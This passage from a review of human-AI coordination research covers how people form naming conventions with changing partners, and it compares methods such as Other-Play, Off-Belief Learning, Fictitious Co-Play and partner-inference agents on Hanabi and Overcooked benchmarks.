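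| **First description for each later partner** | Stays short | Stays long | Gradually becomes shorter | Gradually became shorter |
| **Agreement between people not playing each other** | Rises | Stays near chance | Rises | Rose |

The pooled model also wrongly predicts that agreement will fall when people change partners. In simulations, its agents kept using names learned from their first partner with their second, and agreement between current partners fell from 99% to 85%, whereas people showed no detectable fall.

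The full calculation is unmanageable with a realistic vocabulary, so the model describes what people's inferences achieve but doesn't specify how the brain makes them. Artificial agents that infer their partner's type have to approximate a similar calculation.

### A simple averaging rule

A much simpler rule shows how the balance should shift with experience. It applies when someone is estimating a single quantity, such as how many seconds a colleague takes to fetch a plate:

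$$\text{estimate}=w\times\text{this person's average}+(1-w)\times\text{the general average},\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of interactions so far, and $k$ is the noise in one interaction divided by the variation between people, with both measured as variances. Suppose that people in general take 10 seconds, and individuals' own averages have a standard deviation of 2 seconds. One person's separate trips have a standard deviation of 4 seconds, so $k$ = 16/4 = 4. If a particular colleague has averaged 6 seconds so far, the estimates are:

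| Interactions with this colleague | Weight on the colleague | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 seconds |
| 1 | 0.2 | 9.2 seconds |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 seconds |
| 16 | 0.8 | 6.8 seconds |

The two rival models correspond to extreme values of $k$. If people do not differ at all, $k$ is infinite and the individual's record gets no special weight. If they differ without limit, $k$ is zero and a single interaction outweighs everything known about other people. A cook's preferred direction round a corridor probably has a low $k$, since cooks differ and one lap is enough to show which way someone goes.

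This rule is a simplified illustration of Hawkins and colleagues' model. It keeps the general average fixed, whereas their model revises it with every partner. It also gives old and new interactions equal weight. In several of their simulations, an observation lost 20% of its weight with each trial. At that rate, even an unlimited number of past observations would carry only as much weight as five new ones, so with $k$ = 4 the weight on the individual could never exceed 5/9, or about 0.56.

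### Is it only practice?

People might also do better with each new partner simply because they are getting better at describing tangrams. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of their data. Practice alone cannot explain why descriptions became longer when the partner changed. But if people treated partners as unrelated and also improved with practice, their first descriptions would still get shorter from one partner to the next. The best evidence against this explanation is that people in the same group converged on similar names, which differed from group to group, and general skill at describing shapes would not produce that pattern.

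The evidence about practice within a single pair is better. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) had 151 pairs play a game with ten tangrams, five of which were targets in every round and five only once. Pairs became faster, briefer and more accurate mainly on the repeated shapes, so most of the gain came from having discussed those particular shapes. After the game, partners' descriptions of similar shapes they had never discussed were also slightly more alike than before. This fits the earlier point that conventions can carry over to new tasks with the same partner. However, nobody changed partners, so the experiment does not settle what people carry over to a new one.

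A nonverbal experiment supports the practice explanation. In Mohan and Biro (2026), *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, two people each saw the same two colours on a screen and scored if they clicked the same one. With seven colours in all, the best solution was a shared ranking of them. Players who had established a ranking with one partner later played with a newcomer. The pairs that reached a new convention took 121 trials on average, compared with 175 for pairs of beginners under the same conditions. The new rankings did not resemble the old ones, so the experienced players' advantage came from knowing how to form a convention.

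This is only weak evidence against the hierarchical model, though. The second session came 42 to 126 days after the first, and only two of the 21 returning players could recall their old ranking with reasonable accuracy. The returning players had also had only one previous partner, and under the model, people should generalise cautiously from one partner.

Another experiment, described in *Instituting interaction*, suggests that meeting several people has an effect beyond that of practice. Players in a maze game had to tell each other where they were. Some kept the same partner, while others changed partners within a closed community. The communities were more likely to converge on an abstract coordinate system, like the one for squares on a chessboard, which also worked in mazes of other shapes. Practice alone would not obviously favour the people who kept changing partners.

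Practice probably explains some of the improvement with new partners, but not the spread of particular names. An experiment could separate the effect of practice from that of shared names by pairing some players with a partner from their own group and others with an equally experienced partner from a different group.

### From words to joint action

Hawkins and colleagues argue that the same learning should occur in any medium people use to communicate. They cite a drawing game in which communities of eight gradually carried their drawings over to new partners, although that study had only four communities. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes a physical task in which one player told another how to build a tower. What the pairs shared was still a set of words, as instructions about single blocks gave way over twelve trials to phrases such as "build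 an arch".

Two people moving an object together have fewer ways to deal with uncertainty than two people talking. A speaker can add a second description in case the first fails, but someone holding one side of a handle cannot push it in two directions at once.

Even so, people do learn about particular partners through touch and movement. In *Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task* (Heidersberger, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), 44 people worked in pairs to guide a metal ring along a bent copper pipe without touching it. After 15 trials together, everyone did one block with the same partner and one with a new partner, in an order that varied between groups. Familiar pairs did well immediately, while new pairs had to retrain. People in new pairs had practised the task just as much, so the amount of practice cannot explain the difference. But each person had only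 two partners, too few to show whether people build up expectations about partners in general, as they do with names.

Some physical tasks seem to involve no such learning. *Motion Plan Changes Predictably in Dyadic Reaching* (Takagi, Beckers and Burdet, 2016) studied rigidly connected pairs who reached for a target together. Their movements were very consistent from trial to trial, and a computational model indicated that each person followed a fixed plan that did not depend on the partner's behaviour. This may be because knowing the partner helps little in reaching, unlike in threading a ring along a pipe.

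Overcooked is closer to the tasks that designers of AI partners study. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 episodes in the Cramped Room kitchen with the same partner. The analysis covered 18 pairs of people and 23 people who each played with an AI. The AI had trained by self-play and used the same policy in every episode.

The human pairs' scores improved steadily over the 20 episodes, while the human-AI pairs' scores stayed roughly level, with no statistically significant change. The people in the human-AI pairs took on a growing share of the deliveries, but their teams delivered no more soup.

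The difference between human pairs and human-AI pairs may have causes other than both human partners adapting. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the AI was skilled enough from the start to do most of the task by itself, which may have hidden whatever the person was learning. Human pairs also contained two beginners who could get better at the game, while human-AI pairs had only one. McDonald and Gonzalez recruited the two groups in separate rounds, and they present the study as a demonstration of their software, not as a definitive experiment. Giving people in the human pairs new partners after the twentieth episode would show how much of their improvement depended on knowing each other.

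## Simulated tests of agents trained to work with strangers

An agent trained by self-play has only worked with a copy of itself, so its policy depends on habits that a stranger may not share. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing what the agent can learn from its copy or by training it with other partners.

### Why self-play produces private conventions

Self-play looks for the joint policy $\pi$ with the highest expected score $J$, where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of it:

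$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$$

This objective does not measure whether a stranger could guess the convention. Suppose that early in training for Hanabi, one copy happens to hint "blue" slightly more often when its partner's leftmost card is playable. The partner then does slightly better by playing that card after a "blue" hint. This makes the hint more useful, so the first copy gives it more often, and the pattern becomes a convention. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives this convention as an example of one that raises self-play scores but does not help with unfamiliar partners.

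Hanabi's rules treat the five colours alike, so one training run might give "red" the meaning that another run gives a different colour. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to relabel the colours, so a policy that gives each colour a different meaning has 120 versions, all with the same self-play score. Hu and colleagues, who devised the lever game, found an agent that hinted one colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

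### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, needs a list of the game's symmetries, $\Phi$. These are the ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the copy's policy goes through a randomly chosen relabelling $\phi$. Training looks for the policy with the best average score over all $|\Phi|$ relabellings:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{\phi\in\Phi}J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

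In the lever game, the relabellings shuffle the nine 1-point levers, so an agent that always pulls one of them rarely matches its relabelled copy. The 0.9-point lever is not shuffled, so the agent learns to pull that one, as two careful strangers would.

In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the colours separately for each player during training. One player's "blue" may be the other's "yellow", so a private meaning for "blue" is useless. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to an existing learning method and trained 12 agents. Their average cross-play score was 15.32, compared with 2.52 without Other-Play, while self-play scores stayed near 24. When the agents also had to predict which of their cards were playable, Other-Play raised the cross-play average from 17.65 to 22.07.

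Shuffling colours removes only the conventions that depend on which colour a player names. One Other-Play agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works just as well after a shuffle. Other-Play also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, point out that it may amount to self-play if the game has no symmetries or nobody has identified them.

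### Off-Belief Learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) went further in *Off-Belief Learning* by stopping the agent from reading hidden meanings into past actions. The agent learns to act as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually a random one, chose every past action and both players will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. A random player is equally likely to hint "blue" whether or not the leftmost card is playable, so the agent learns from the hint only that certain cards are blue. This information is *grounded* because it follows from the rules.

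Many full histories $\tau$, including hidden cards, may fit what a player has seen and done. Let $b_0(\tau)$ be the probability of each one if everyone had followed $\pi_0$, and $V_1(\tau)$ the expected score from that point if everyone follows $\pi_1$. The agent values its position as

$$\sum_{\tau}b_0(\tau)\,V_1(\tau)$$

In training, a separate model generates an imaginary hand for the agent that fits these beliefs. The software simulates the next moves from that hand and uses the outcome to update the policy.

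The paper illustrates the effect with a small game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, but Bob can also quit, which earns them 0.5 points. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or quit, which earns them 1 point.

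Self-play agents invent a code for the light and score 10 with their training partners. About half of the training runs settle on "on means dog" and the rest on the opposite, so separately trained pairs score either 10 or −10. With Off-Belief Learning, the light tells Bob nothing, so his best move after seeing it would be to quit. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and every pair scores 5 (10 minus 5 for removing the barrier), whether or not its members trained together.

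Hu and colleagues proved that there is only one Off-Belief Learning policy for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. This is because beliefs about the past depend only on $\pi_0$, so the policy can be worked out backwards from the last move, with a single answer at each step. Two designers working independently will therefore, in principle, build the same agent, and neither has to list the game's symmetries.

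This guarantee holds only when players take turns. If both choose at once, as in the ten-round game with conventions A and B, a single round of Off-Belief Learning is identical to self-play and may settle on either convention. Designers can avoid this by treating one player as moving first, but they must then agree on which player.

An agent that draws no conclusions from its partner's choices also misses sensible ones, such as that a partner who points out a card probably has a reason. The method can restore these inferences gradually. A level-2 agent uses the level-1 policy as its $\pi_0$, so it assumes that past hints came from someone sharing useful facts; level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes each later level as free to interpret more of what its partner has done.

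At level 1, agents averaged 20.85 of Hanabi's 25 points in cross-play, so a team can score that high without conventions. At level 4, they averaged 23.76. But an agent at any level interprets every partner's moves in the same way. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture how people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions during a game.

### Training with a population of partners

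Other designers keep ordinary training but change the partners. If $\mu_z$ is the policy of partner $z$, and $\mathcal{D}$ describes how often each partner appears, the agent learns the policy with the best average score:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V(\pi,\mu_z)\right]$$

The best-known early example is Fictitious Co-Play, from Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. It has two stages:

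1. Train 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that they form different conventions. Save each one before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from beginners to experts.
2. Freeze these partners and train one new agent as the best response to all of them. The partners cannot change, so the new agent has to fit in with them.

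Fictitious Co-Play agents performed much better in Overcooked because they also trained with the less skilled partners. With a *human proxy*, a model trained to imitate human play, they delivered 10.6 soups per episode, while agents trained with only the 32 finished partners delivered 4.7. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

In a study with 114 people, teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained through self-play, alongside a population of other learning agents, or with a model of human play. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. It had a memory, so it could have learned to recognise different kinds of partner, but the average score is not enough to tell whether it did.

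An agent trained to maximise its average score can also work poorly with some partners, which Li and colleagues call cooperative incompatibility. Suppose one policy scores 10 with 90 of the 96 partners and 0 with the other six, while another scores 9 with everyone. The first averages about 9.4 and the second 9, so training favours the policy that fails with six partners.

### Newer ways to produce partners

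Strouse and colleagues warned that complex games might need an unrealistically large population of partners. Training partners to score badly with each other, as in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), is one way to get more variety from fewer of them. But partners can then learn to sabotage the game. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe partners that open with a "handshake" and turn hostile if the other player gets it wrong. The handshake is much like the secret code that Loftin and colleagues used in their proofs. Training with such partners teaches an agent little about people.

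*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces **GAMMA**, a method that builds a model that can produce new partners. One neural network compresses a record of a player's game into a short list of numbers, $z$, which represents the player's style. A second network uses $z$ and the player's past moves to predict the next move. Drawing a new $z$ at random for each training episode gives the agent a new partner, often with a style between those in the data.

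Liang and colleagues tested this with 80 people. Their hardest kitchen allowed both onion and tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. In that kitchen, teams with a GAMMA agent scored 88 on average, compared with 64 for teams with an agent that had trained directly with the population behind the model. The model still depends on its data. When Liang and colleagues built it from a population that had never learned to use tomatoes, it produced no partners that used them.

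**GOAT**, the method from Chaudhary and colleagues, searches such a model for partners the agent handles badly. A second network, the adversary, chooses $z$ to maximise

$$\text{regret}=V(\pi_P,\pi_P)-V(\pi_P,\pi_C)$$

where $\pi_P$ is the simulated partner and $\pi_C$ is the agent in training. This is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. If the adversary simply looked for low scores, it could choose a partner that stands in a corner, and in one comparison it did. Such a partner scores 0 with its copy and 0 with the agent, so its regret is 0. A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60 and is worth practising with. The adversary cannot alter the model that produces the partners, so it has no way to teach them sabotage.

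In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA in the kitchen with two soups but did not differ significantly from it in Counter Circuit. The significance tests deserve some caution because one p-value is about $10^{-180}$, far smaller than 40 people could plausibly produce. This suggests that the tests counted many observations from the same person as independent.

**State blocking** (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*) penalises partners for getting close to randomly chosen states of the game, so they have to find another way to do the task. For example, a partner that loses points on one side of a circular corridor may learn to use the other. The method gradually becomes less likely to choose states that the task requires, such as picking up an onion. The main agent faces no penalties and trains partly with these partners and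 partly with copies of itself. This approach doesn't need a large population or a model of past games.

In Coordination Ring, agents trained with state blocking averaged 316 in cross-play. The next best method, which trains agents across many different kitchens, averaged 175, and plain self-play averaged 41. The comparison may somewhat favour state blocking, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment but followed the official implementations of the other methods.

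### Learning a new partner after training

All these methods try to prepare the agent before it meets anyone. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, asked how quickly an agent could improve if it kept learning with its new partner. Their measure, *adaptation regret*, adds up the points that agent $i$ loses over $T$ games with partner $j$:

$$R_T(i,j)=T\,C_j^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_{ij}^t\right]$$

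Here $C_{ij}^t$ is the pair's score in game $t$, and $C_j^*$ is the best possible score with that partner, which Nekoei and colleagues set at 25, the maximum score in Hanabi.

The measure combines how well the agent starts with how fast it improves, so the ranking of two agents can depend on $T$. Suppose one agent scores 15 in every game, while another starts at 5, gains 2 points per game until it reaches 23 in the tenth, and stays there. After ten games, the steady agent has a regret of 100 and the improving agent 110. After 20 games, their regrets are 200 and 130.

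Nekoei and colleagues trained a pool of Hanabi agents to serve as partners, using 16 network designs. They trained them with Off-Belief Learning and two simpler methods, each with and without Other-Play. One of the simpler methods was *independent Q-learning*, in which each player estimates the value of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment.

From this pool they chose sets of partners that could score highly with some teammate but differed in how well they played with each other. They measured a set's diversity as

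$$D=1-\frac{\bar{C}}{25}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average score when two different partners from the set play with each other. If every pair scores 25, $D$ is 0. If every pair scores 0, $D$ is 1. The partners stayed fixed during the test, while the learning agent updated its network using the same rule whatever its original training.

Off-Belief Learning agents did well with other agents trained the same way but poorly with agents trained by the simpler methods. They needed millions of interactions to adjust to these partners. At ten minutes a game, even one million games would take a person 19 years of continuous play.

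In most cases, independent Q-learners adapted just as quickly as the agents trained to work with strangers. With the most diverse partners, the Q-learner and the Off-Belief Learning agent started at about the same score. The Q-learner was ahead after 20,000 games, and the Off-Belief Learning agent overtook it only after 200,000. The Off-Belief Learning agent's higher final score is weaker evidence of good adaptation because one of the partners was also an Off-Belief Learning agent. Adding Other-Play to the simpler methods made them worse at adapting.

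Nekoei and colleagues then varied the training settings. Storing fewer past games and updating more often helped up to a point, but no method adapted well within a few thousand games, even after careful tuning.

The agents in these results adapted by retraining their networks, and their original training had not rewarded quick adjustment, so the results do not show that adaptation has to be slow. The recurrent agents that Mon-Williams and colleagues built in 2025, and some of the programs that Chirra and colleagues' language models wrote in 2026, adjusted to a partner during play without retraining. The tasks and partners differ, so the speeds are not directly comparable, but both results suggest that agents can learn to adapt before they meet the partner.

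### What cross-play can show

Cross-play takes little effort and can reveal conventions that arose by chance in one training run, but not habits that every run shares. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) also tested agents with other partners. K-level reasoning starts with a random player and trains each level as the best response to the level below. Besides cross-play, the tests used Color Bot, which had earned extra reward for colour hints early in training, and Clone Bot, a human proxy trained on 208,974 online games.

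| Training method | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-Play** | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| **K-level reasoning, one level at a time** | 17.17 | 14.80 | 13.03 |
| **K-level reasoning, all levels together** | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.86 |
| **Off-Belief Learning, level 4** | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.00 |

Other-Play beats the one-level-at-a-time method by 4.6 points in cross-play but trails it by 4.5 with Clone Bot, probably because Other-Play agents almost always point out a playable card by its rank. They all share this habit, so it does no harm when they play each other, but Color Bot and people do not always follow it.

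The same problem appeared with real players. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They chose a self-play agent that did well in cross-play, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. With people it averaged 9.15, even though teams kept their points after losing their last life. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people.

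In Overcooked, agents may share a habit of making the same recipe. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup. Every self-play partner learns to make onion soup, so a Fictitious Co-Play agent never practises with anyone who prefers tomatoes, and it spoils the soup when paired with a person who does. Pairing such agents with each other would not reveal this failure, no matter how many training runs the test included.

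Agents can have a small gap between their self-play and cross-play scores and still perform poorly. In Kang and colleagues' tests in the Forced Coordination kitchen, agents trained with one population method were compatible with each other but cooked very little soup, averaging 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play. State blocking had a larger gap but scored much higher, averaging 193 in self-play and 160 in cross-play.

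Hu and colleagues consider a high cross-play score necessary for working with people, but an adaptive agent could work well with people despite a low score. An agent that switches conventions after every mismatch can fail in all ten rounds of the game with another agent that does the same, but it would lose at most one round with a person who sticks to one convention.

Testing agents with partners trained by other methods removes some of the shared habits, and testing them with human proxies introduces human habits. But Liang and colleagues warn that an agent trained with a human proxy can learn to exploit that kind of model, which would inflate its test score without helping it work with people. A proxy also learns from games that people played with other partners, so its training data doesn't show how they would change their play after a few rounds with the agent being tested.

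## Simulated tests of agents that infer their partner's type

Training with a large population can prepare an agent for many kinds of partner, but the agent often learns to treat them all alike. Some designers therefore give it a way to work out which kind of partner it has.

### A worked example

Suppose 70% of partners follow convention A and the other 30% follow convention B. The agent succeeds if it chooses its partner's convention, and it may be able to watch the partner before choosing. Partners act in character 80% of the time and otherwise do what the other type would do. If the agent sees one B-like action, its belief that the partner follows A falls from 0.7 to

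$$\frac{0.7\times0.2}{0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.8}=\frac{0.14}{0.38}\approx0.37$$

A second B-like action lowers it to 0.13. An A-like action and a B-like action cancel out, so the belief returns to 0.7.

If the agent always chooses the convention it thinks more likely, its chances of success are:

| Actions observed | With A partners | With B partners | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.70 |
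| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

The first observation helps B partners but hurts A partners, because the agent now misidentifies one in five A partners, all of whom it would otherwise have suited perfectly. The second observation raises the average again but hurts B partners. When the two observations conflict, the agent assumes the more common type, so it misidentifies 36% of B partners instead of 20%.

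Some agents hedge instead of choosing the most likely type. In *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023), the agent mixes the best responses to each type in proportion to its beliefs. In this example, such an agent would succeed 58% of the time with no observations, 71% after one and 79% after two. It does worse on average than an agent that commits, but it has a 30% chance of succeeding with a B partner even before it observes anything.

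### Libraries of partner types

The example is a small version of a long-established design. The designers list the possible partner types, prepare a best response to each, and let the agent update its beliefs about its partner's type as it observes the partner's behaviour. *RecBayes* (2025) describes such libraries of types and responses as common practice in ad hoc teamwork. Each entry can pair a team with a task, so that the agent infers what its teammates are trying to do as well as how they do it.

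Early systems depended on hand-written types. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) gives as examples HBA (2013), which used types designed by experts, and PLASTIC (2017), which also started from a fixed set.

A type can describe a partner's abilities rather than its conventions. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) represents partners by ten abilities in its version of Overcooked. One kind of partner cannot pick up vegetables, and another cannot cut ingredients or deliver dishes. An agent that knows its partner cannot cut ingredients knows that it must do the cutting itself. But there are often several good ways to assemble a dish, and the agent cannot tell from its partner's abilities alone which one the partner will use.

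A language model can also use such beliefs to choose its actions. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), a separate program estimates the teammate's role in a burrito kitchen and adds a summary to the model's prompt. The model then describes the teammate's likely role, predicts the teammate's intention and chooses its own action. It is instructed to avoid duplicating the teammate's work.

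### Learned summaries of a partner's behaviour

An agent can also learn what is worth noting about a partner. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) presents LIAM, a method that trains two networks. The first compresses the agent's own observations and actions into a short list of numbers, and the second is trained to reconstruct what the partner saw and did from that list. The list therefore has to contain whatever helps to predict the partner. After training, the agent keeps only the first network, so it no longer needs access to the partner's observations.

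In one test, two agents each had to walk to the landmark of their own colour, but each could see only the other's colour. They could send messages, whose meaning depended on the partner's policy. After ten steps, the LIAM agent's summary identified its own colour with more than 90% accuracy. In one episode, the agent had wrongly concluded by step 7 that its colour was blue and headed for the blue landmark, but it turned back after trying more messages and watching how its partner reacted.

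Papoudakis and colleagues also tested an agent that tried to identify which of ten policies its partner was using. It scored nearly as well as LIAM in the colour game, where the policies used clearly different messages. In two other games, it could not tell the policies apart and scored lower. Predicting what a partner will do seems more useful than identifying its policy. But the agents were tested with the same ten partners they had trained with, so these results do not show how well LIAM works with new partners.

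*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduces LILI, a method designed for partners who change from one interaction to the next. LILI summarises the last interaction and uses the summary to predict what the agent will experience in the next. Unlike LIAM, it never needs the partner's observations, even in training.

Xie and colleagues tested LILI with two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the other robot had last blocked. A robot without a summary of its opponent learned to guard one half of the table and blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91%. When blocks on the left earned a bonus, LILI also learned to choose where to block so that the striker aimed left 41% of the time, instead of about a third. Air hockey is competitive, but an agent in a cooperative task could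 use the same kind of prediction to anticipate a partner who reacts to it.

### Rewarding an agent for finding out

LIAM and LILI learn from whatever the agent happens to observe, which may not be enough when the partner is often out of sight. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, therefore gave their agent a bonus for finding out about its partner. During training, their method, PACE, uses the reward

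$$r+c\,P(\text{true partner}\mid\text{history})$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $c$ is the weight of the bonus. A network estimates the probability of each partner in the training population from what the agent has seen. If it gives the right one a probability of 0.9, the agent earns a bonus of $0.9c$. The weight falls to zero before training ends. There is no bonus with a stranger, since nobody can tell the agent the right answer.

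The agent prepared dishes on one side of a kitchen counter, and a partner on the other side delivered them. There were nine recipes, and each partner handled only the ingredients and dishes of its favourite. A wall hid half of the kitchen, so the agent had to walk past it to see that half, and it earned nothing for the trip itself.

In sessions of five episodes with new partners, PACE succeeded 55% of the time, and its success rate was similar with a small group of people. Ma and colleagues' versions of LIAM and LILI stayed below 10%, and a recurrent network with no special training about partners reached 11%. Removing the bonus but keeping the identification network reduced PACE's success rate to 17%. Without the bonus, the agent had learned not to visit the hidden room, so it had little evidence to identify its partner, whereas the full version went there about once per session.

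*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a version of Counter Circuit in which the cooks can't see each other when they are on opposite sides of the ring. All three recipes need both onions and tomatoes, and the agent must infer which one its partner is making from what is in the pot and which ingredient the partner goes to fetch.

### Recognising a partner's skill level

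PECAN (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines inference about the partner with a more varied training population. In practice it recognises only whether the partner's skill is low, medium or high, although its designers describe it as identifying the partner's basic policies.

To get the three levels, they saved agents at three stages of training, as in Fictitious Co-Play. For each round of the main agent's training, they made a new partner by mixing policies from one level with random weights. For example, a beginner partner's chance of moving left might be the weighted average of three beginners' chances, with weights of 20%, 50% and 30%. A classifier learned to recognise a partner's level from past episodes, and the main agent learned to use that label when choosing actions.

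Lou and colleagues tested the resulting agent with a human proxy in Overcooked. Removing the classifier lowered the average score by 14.4 points, and removing the mixtures lowered it by 18.1. Replacing the classifier's label with a random one also lowered the agent's score in the Asymmetric Advantages layout. This is good evidence that the agent used the label, because nothing else had changed. But the label carries no information about conventions, so two experts who prefer opposite directions round a corridor would both be labelled highly skilled. Lou and colleagues left recognising such patterns for future work.

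### Separating the task from the partner

Shih and colleagues, whose distinction between skills and conventions appeared earlier, built it into the structure of an agent. The agent has one *task module*, which it uses with everyone, and a separate *partner module* for each partner. It multiplies their outputs to choose an action:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto g(a\mid s)\,h_i(a\mid z)$$

Here $g$ is the task module, $h_i$ is the module for partner $i$, and $z$ is a summary of the situation that the task module passes on.

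An extra term in training pushes the task module towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. If everyone has to pull the same lever, the task module learns to pull that lever. If two levers are equally good and half of the partners use each, it gives each of them a probability of 0.5 and every other lever zero. Suppose the module for a particular partner gives the two good levers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying these by the task module's probabilities gives 0.1 and 0.3, so after normalising, the agent pulls the levers 25% and 75% of the time.

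With a new partner, the agent keeps its task module, starts a fresh partner module and continues to train both. It already knows which actions are worth trying, so it mainly has to learn which of them this partner expects. Shih and colleagues tested this in three games:

- *Levers:* in each of four situations, both players choose one of eight levers and score only if they choose the same good one.
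- *Blocks:* two players place a red and a blue block on a small grid, but only one of them can see the target pattern.
- *Hanabi:* a reduced version with one colour and five cards to play.

The comparison agents included one with a single network for every partner, one with separate modules but without the extra training term, and one that used a standard method for learning new tasks quickly. The agents trained with the extra term generally adapted best.

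To reuse conventions in a new task, the agent instead adjusts its task module while playing with half of its old partners, keeping its modules for those partners frozen. It then plays the task with the other half without first practising it with them. Shih and colleagues tested this on lever and block tasks, and their agent beat the one that lacked the extra term. They left out Hanabi because it was hard to change the task while preserving its conventions.

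These results depend on partners keeping their conventions, which Shih and colleagues programmed them to do in the new-task tests. To check this assumption, they asked 23 pairs of people to play a lever game and then a modified version. Pairs coordinated better on the first attempt in situations where the two good levers were the same as before than in those where they had changed. This supports the assumption for familiar parts of a new task, but not for situations that merely resemble the old ones.

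Someone also has to tell the agent which partner it is playing with, and it starts with an untrained module for each new partner. Shih and colleagues assume that a partner's choice in one situation reveals nothing about their choice in another. Using a library of types relies on the opposite assumption, that one turn in a corridor may be enough to predict a cook's direction at every other corner.

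### Hierarchical skills

In two papers from May 2026, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo tested agents that divide their decisions between a *manager* and a *controller*. The manager chooses one of a few skills, and the controller carries it out move by move until the manager picks another. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* introduced a method called PASD, and *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* introduced one called IAD.

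Both methods try to stop the skills from becoming copies of each other, since a manager with six identical skills has nothing to choose between. PASD gives the agent a bonus when the situations that arise under one skill resemble each other, whoever the partner is, and differ from those under other skills. IAD's bonus depends directly on the controller's actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,z)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

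This bonus measures how much the controller's action probabilities under skill $z$ differ from their average over all skills. With two equally common skills, it is 0 if they lead to the same actions and about 0.69 if one always goes left and the other always goes right.

Ahmad and colleagues compared their methods with Fictitious Co-Play and two earlier hierarchical methods. DIAYN learns skills that lead to distinguishable situations, without regard to the partner. HiPT rewards its manager for choosing influential skills but gives its controller only the game's own rewards. All the agents trained with 16 self-play partners, and the tests used 16 others at three stages of training. The average scores were:

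| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | DIAYN | HiPT | PASD | IAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 137.7 | 33.8 | 117.9 | 165.8 | 173.0 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 90.6 | 1.5 | 86.2 | 145.8 | 140.6 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 83.9 | 22.5 | 96.0 | 101.3 | 115.4 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 51.3 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 36.7 | 1.3 | 35.6 | 46.9 | 44.3 |

The two papers give identical scores for the older methods, but neither compares PASD with IAD directly. When paired with a human proxy, PASD and IAD both beat Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens, PASD by 6 to 33 points and IAD by 5 to 44.

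It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from recognising the partner. The manager has a memory, and in demonstrations it chose different skills depending on whether a person walked clockwise or anticlockwise. But the person's current position also differed, so a manager without a memory might have switched skills too. In most kitchens, PASD's training also subtracted 20 points whenever the partner delivered a soup, cancelling the usual reward. The agent may have scored well partly by learning to make the deliveries itself.

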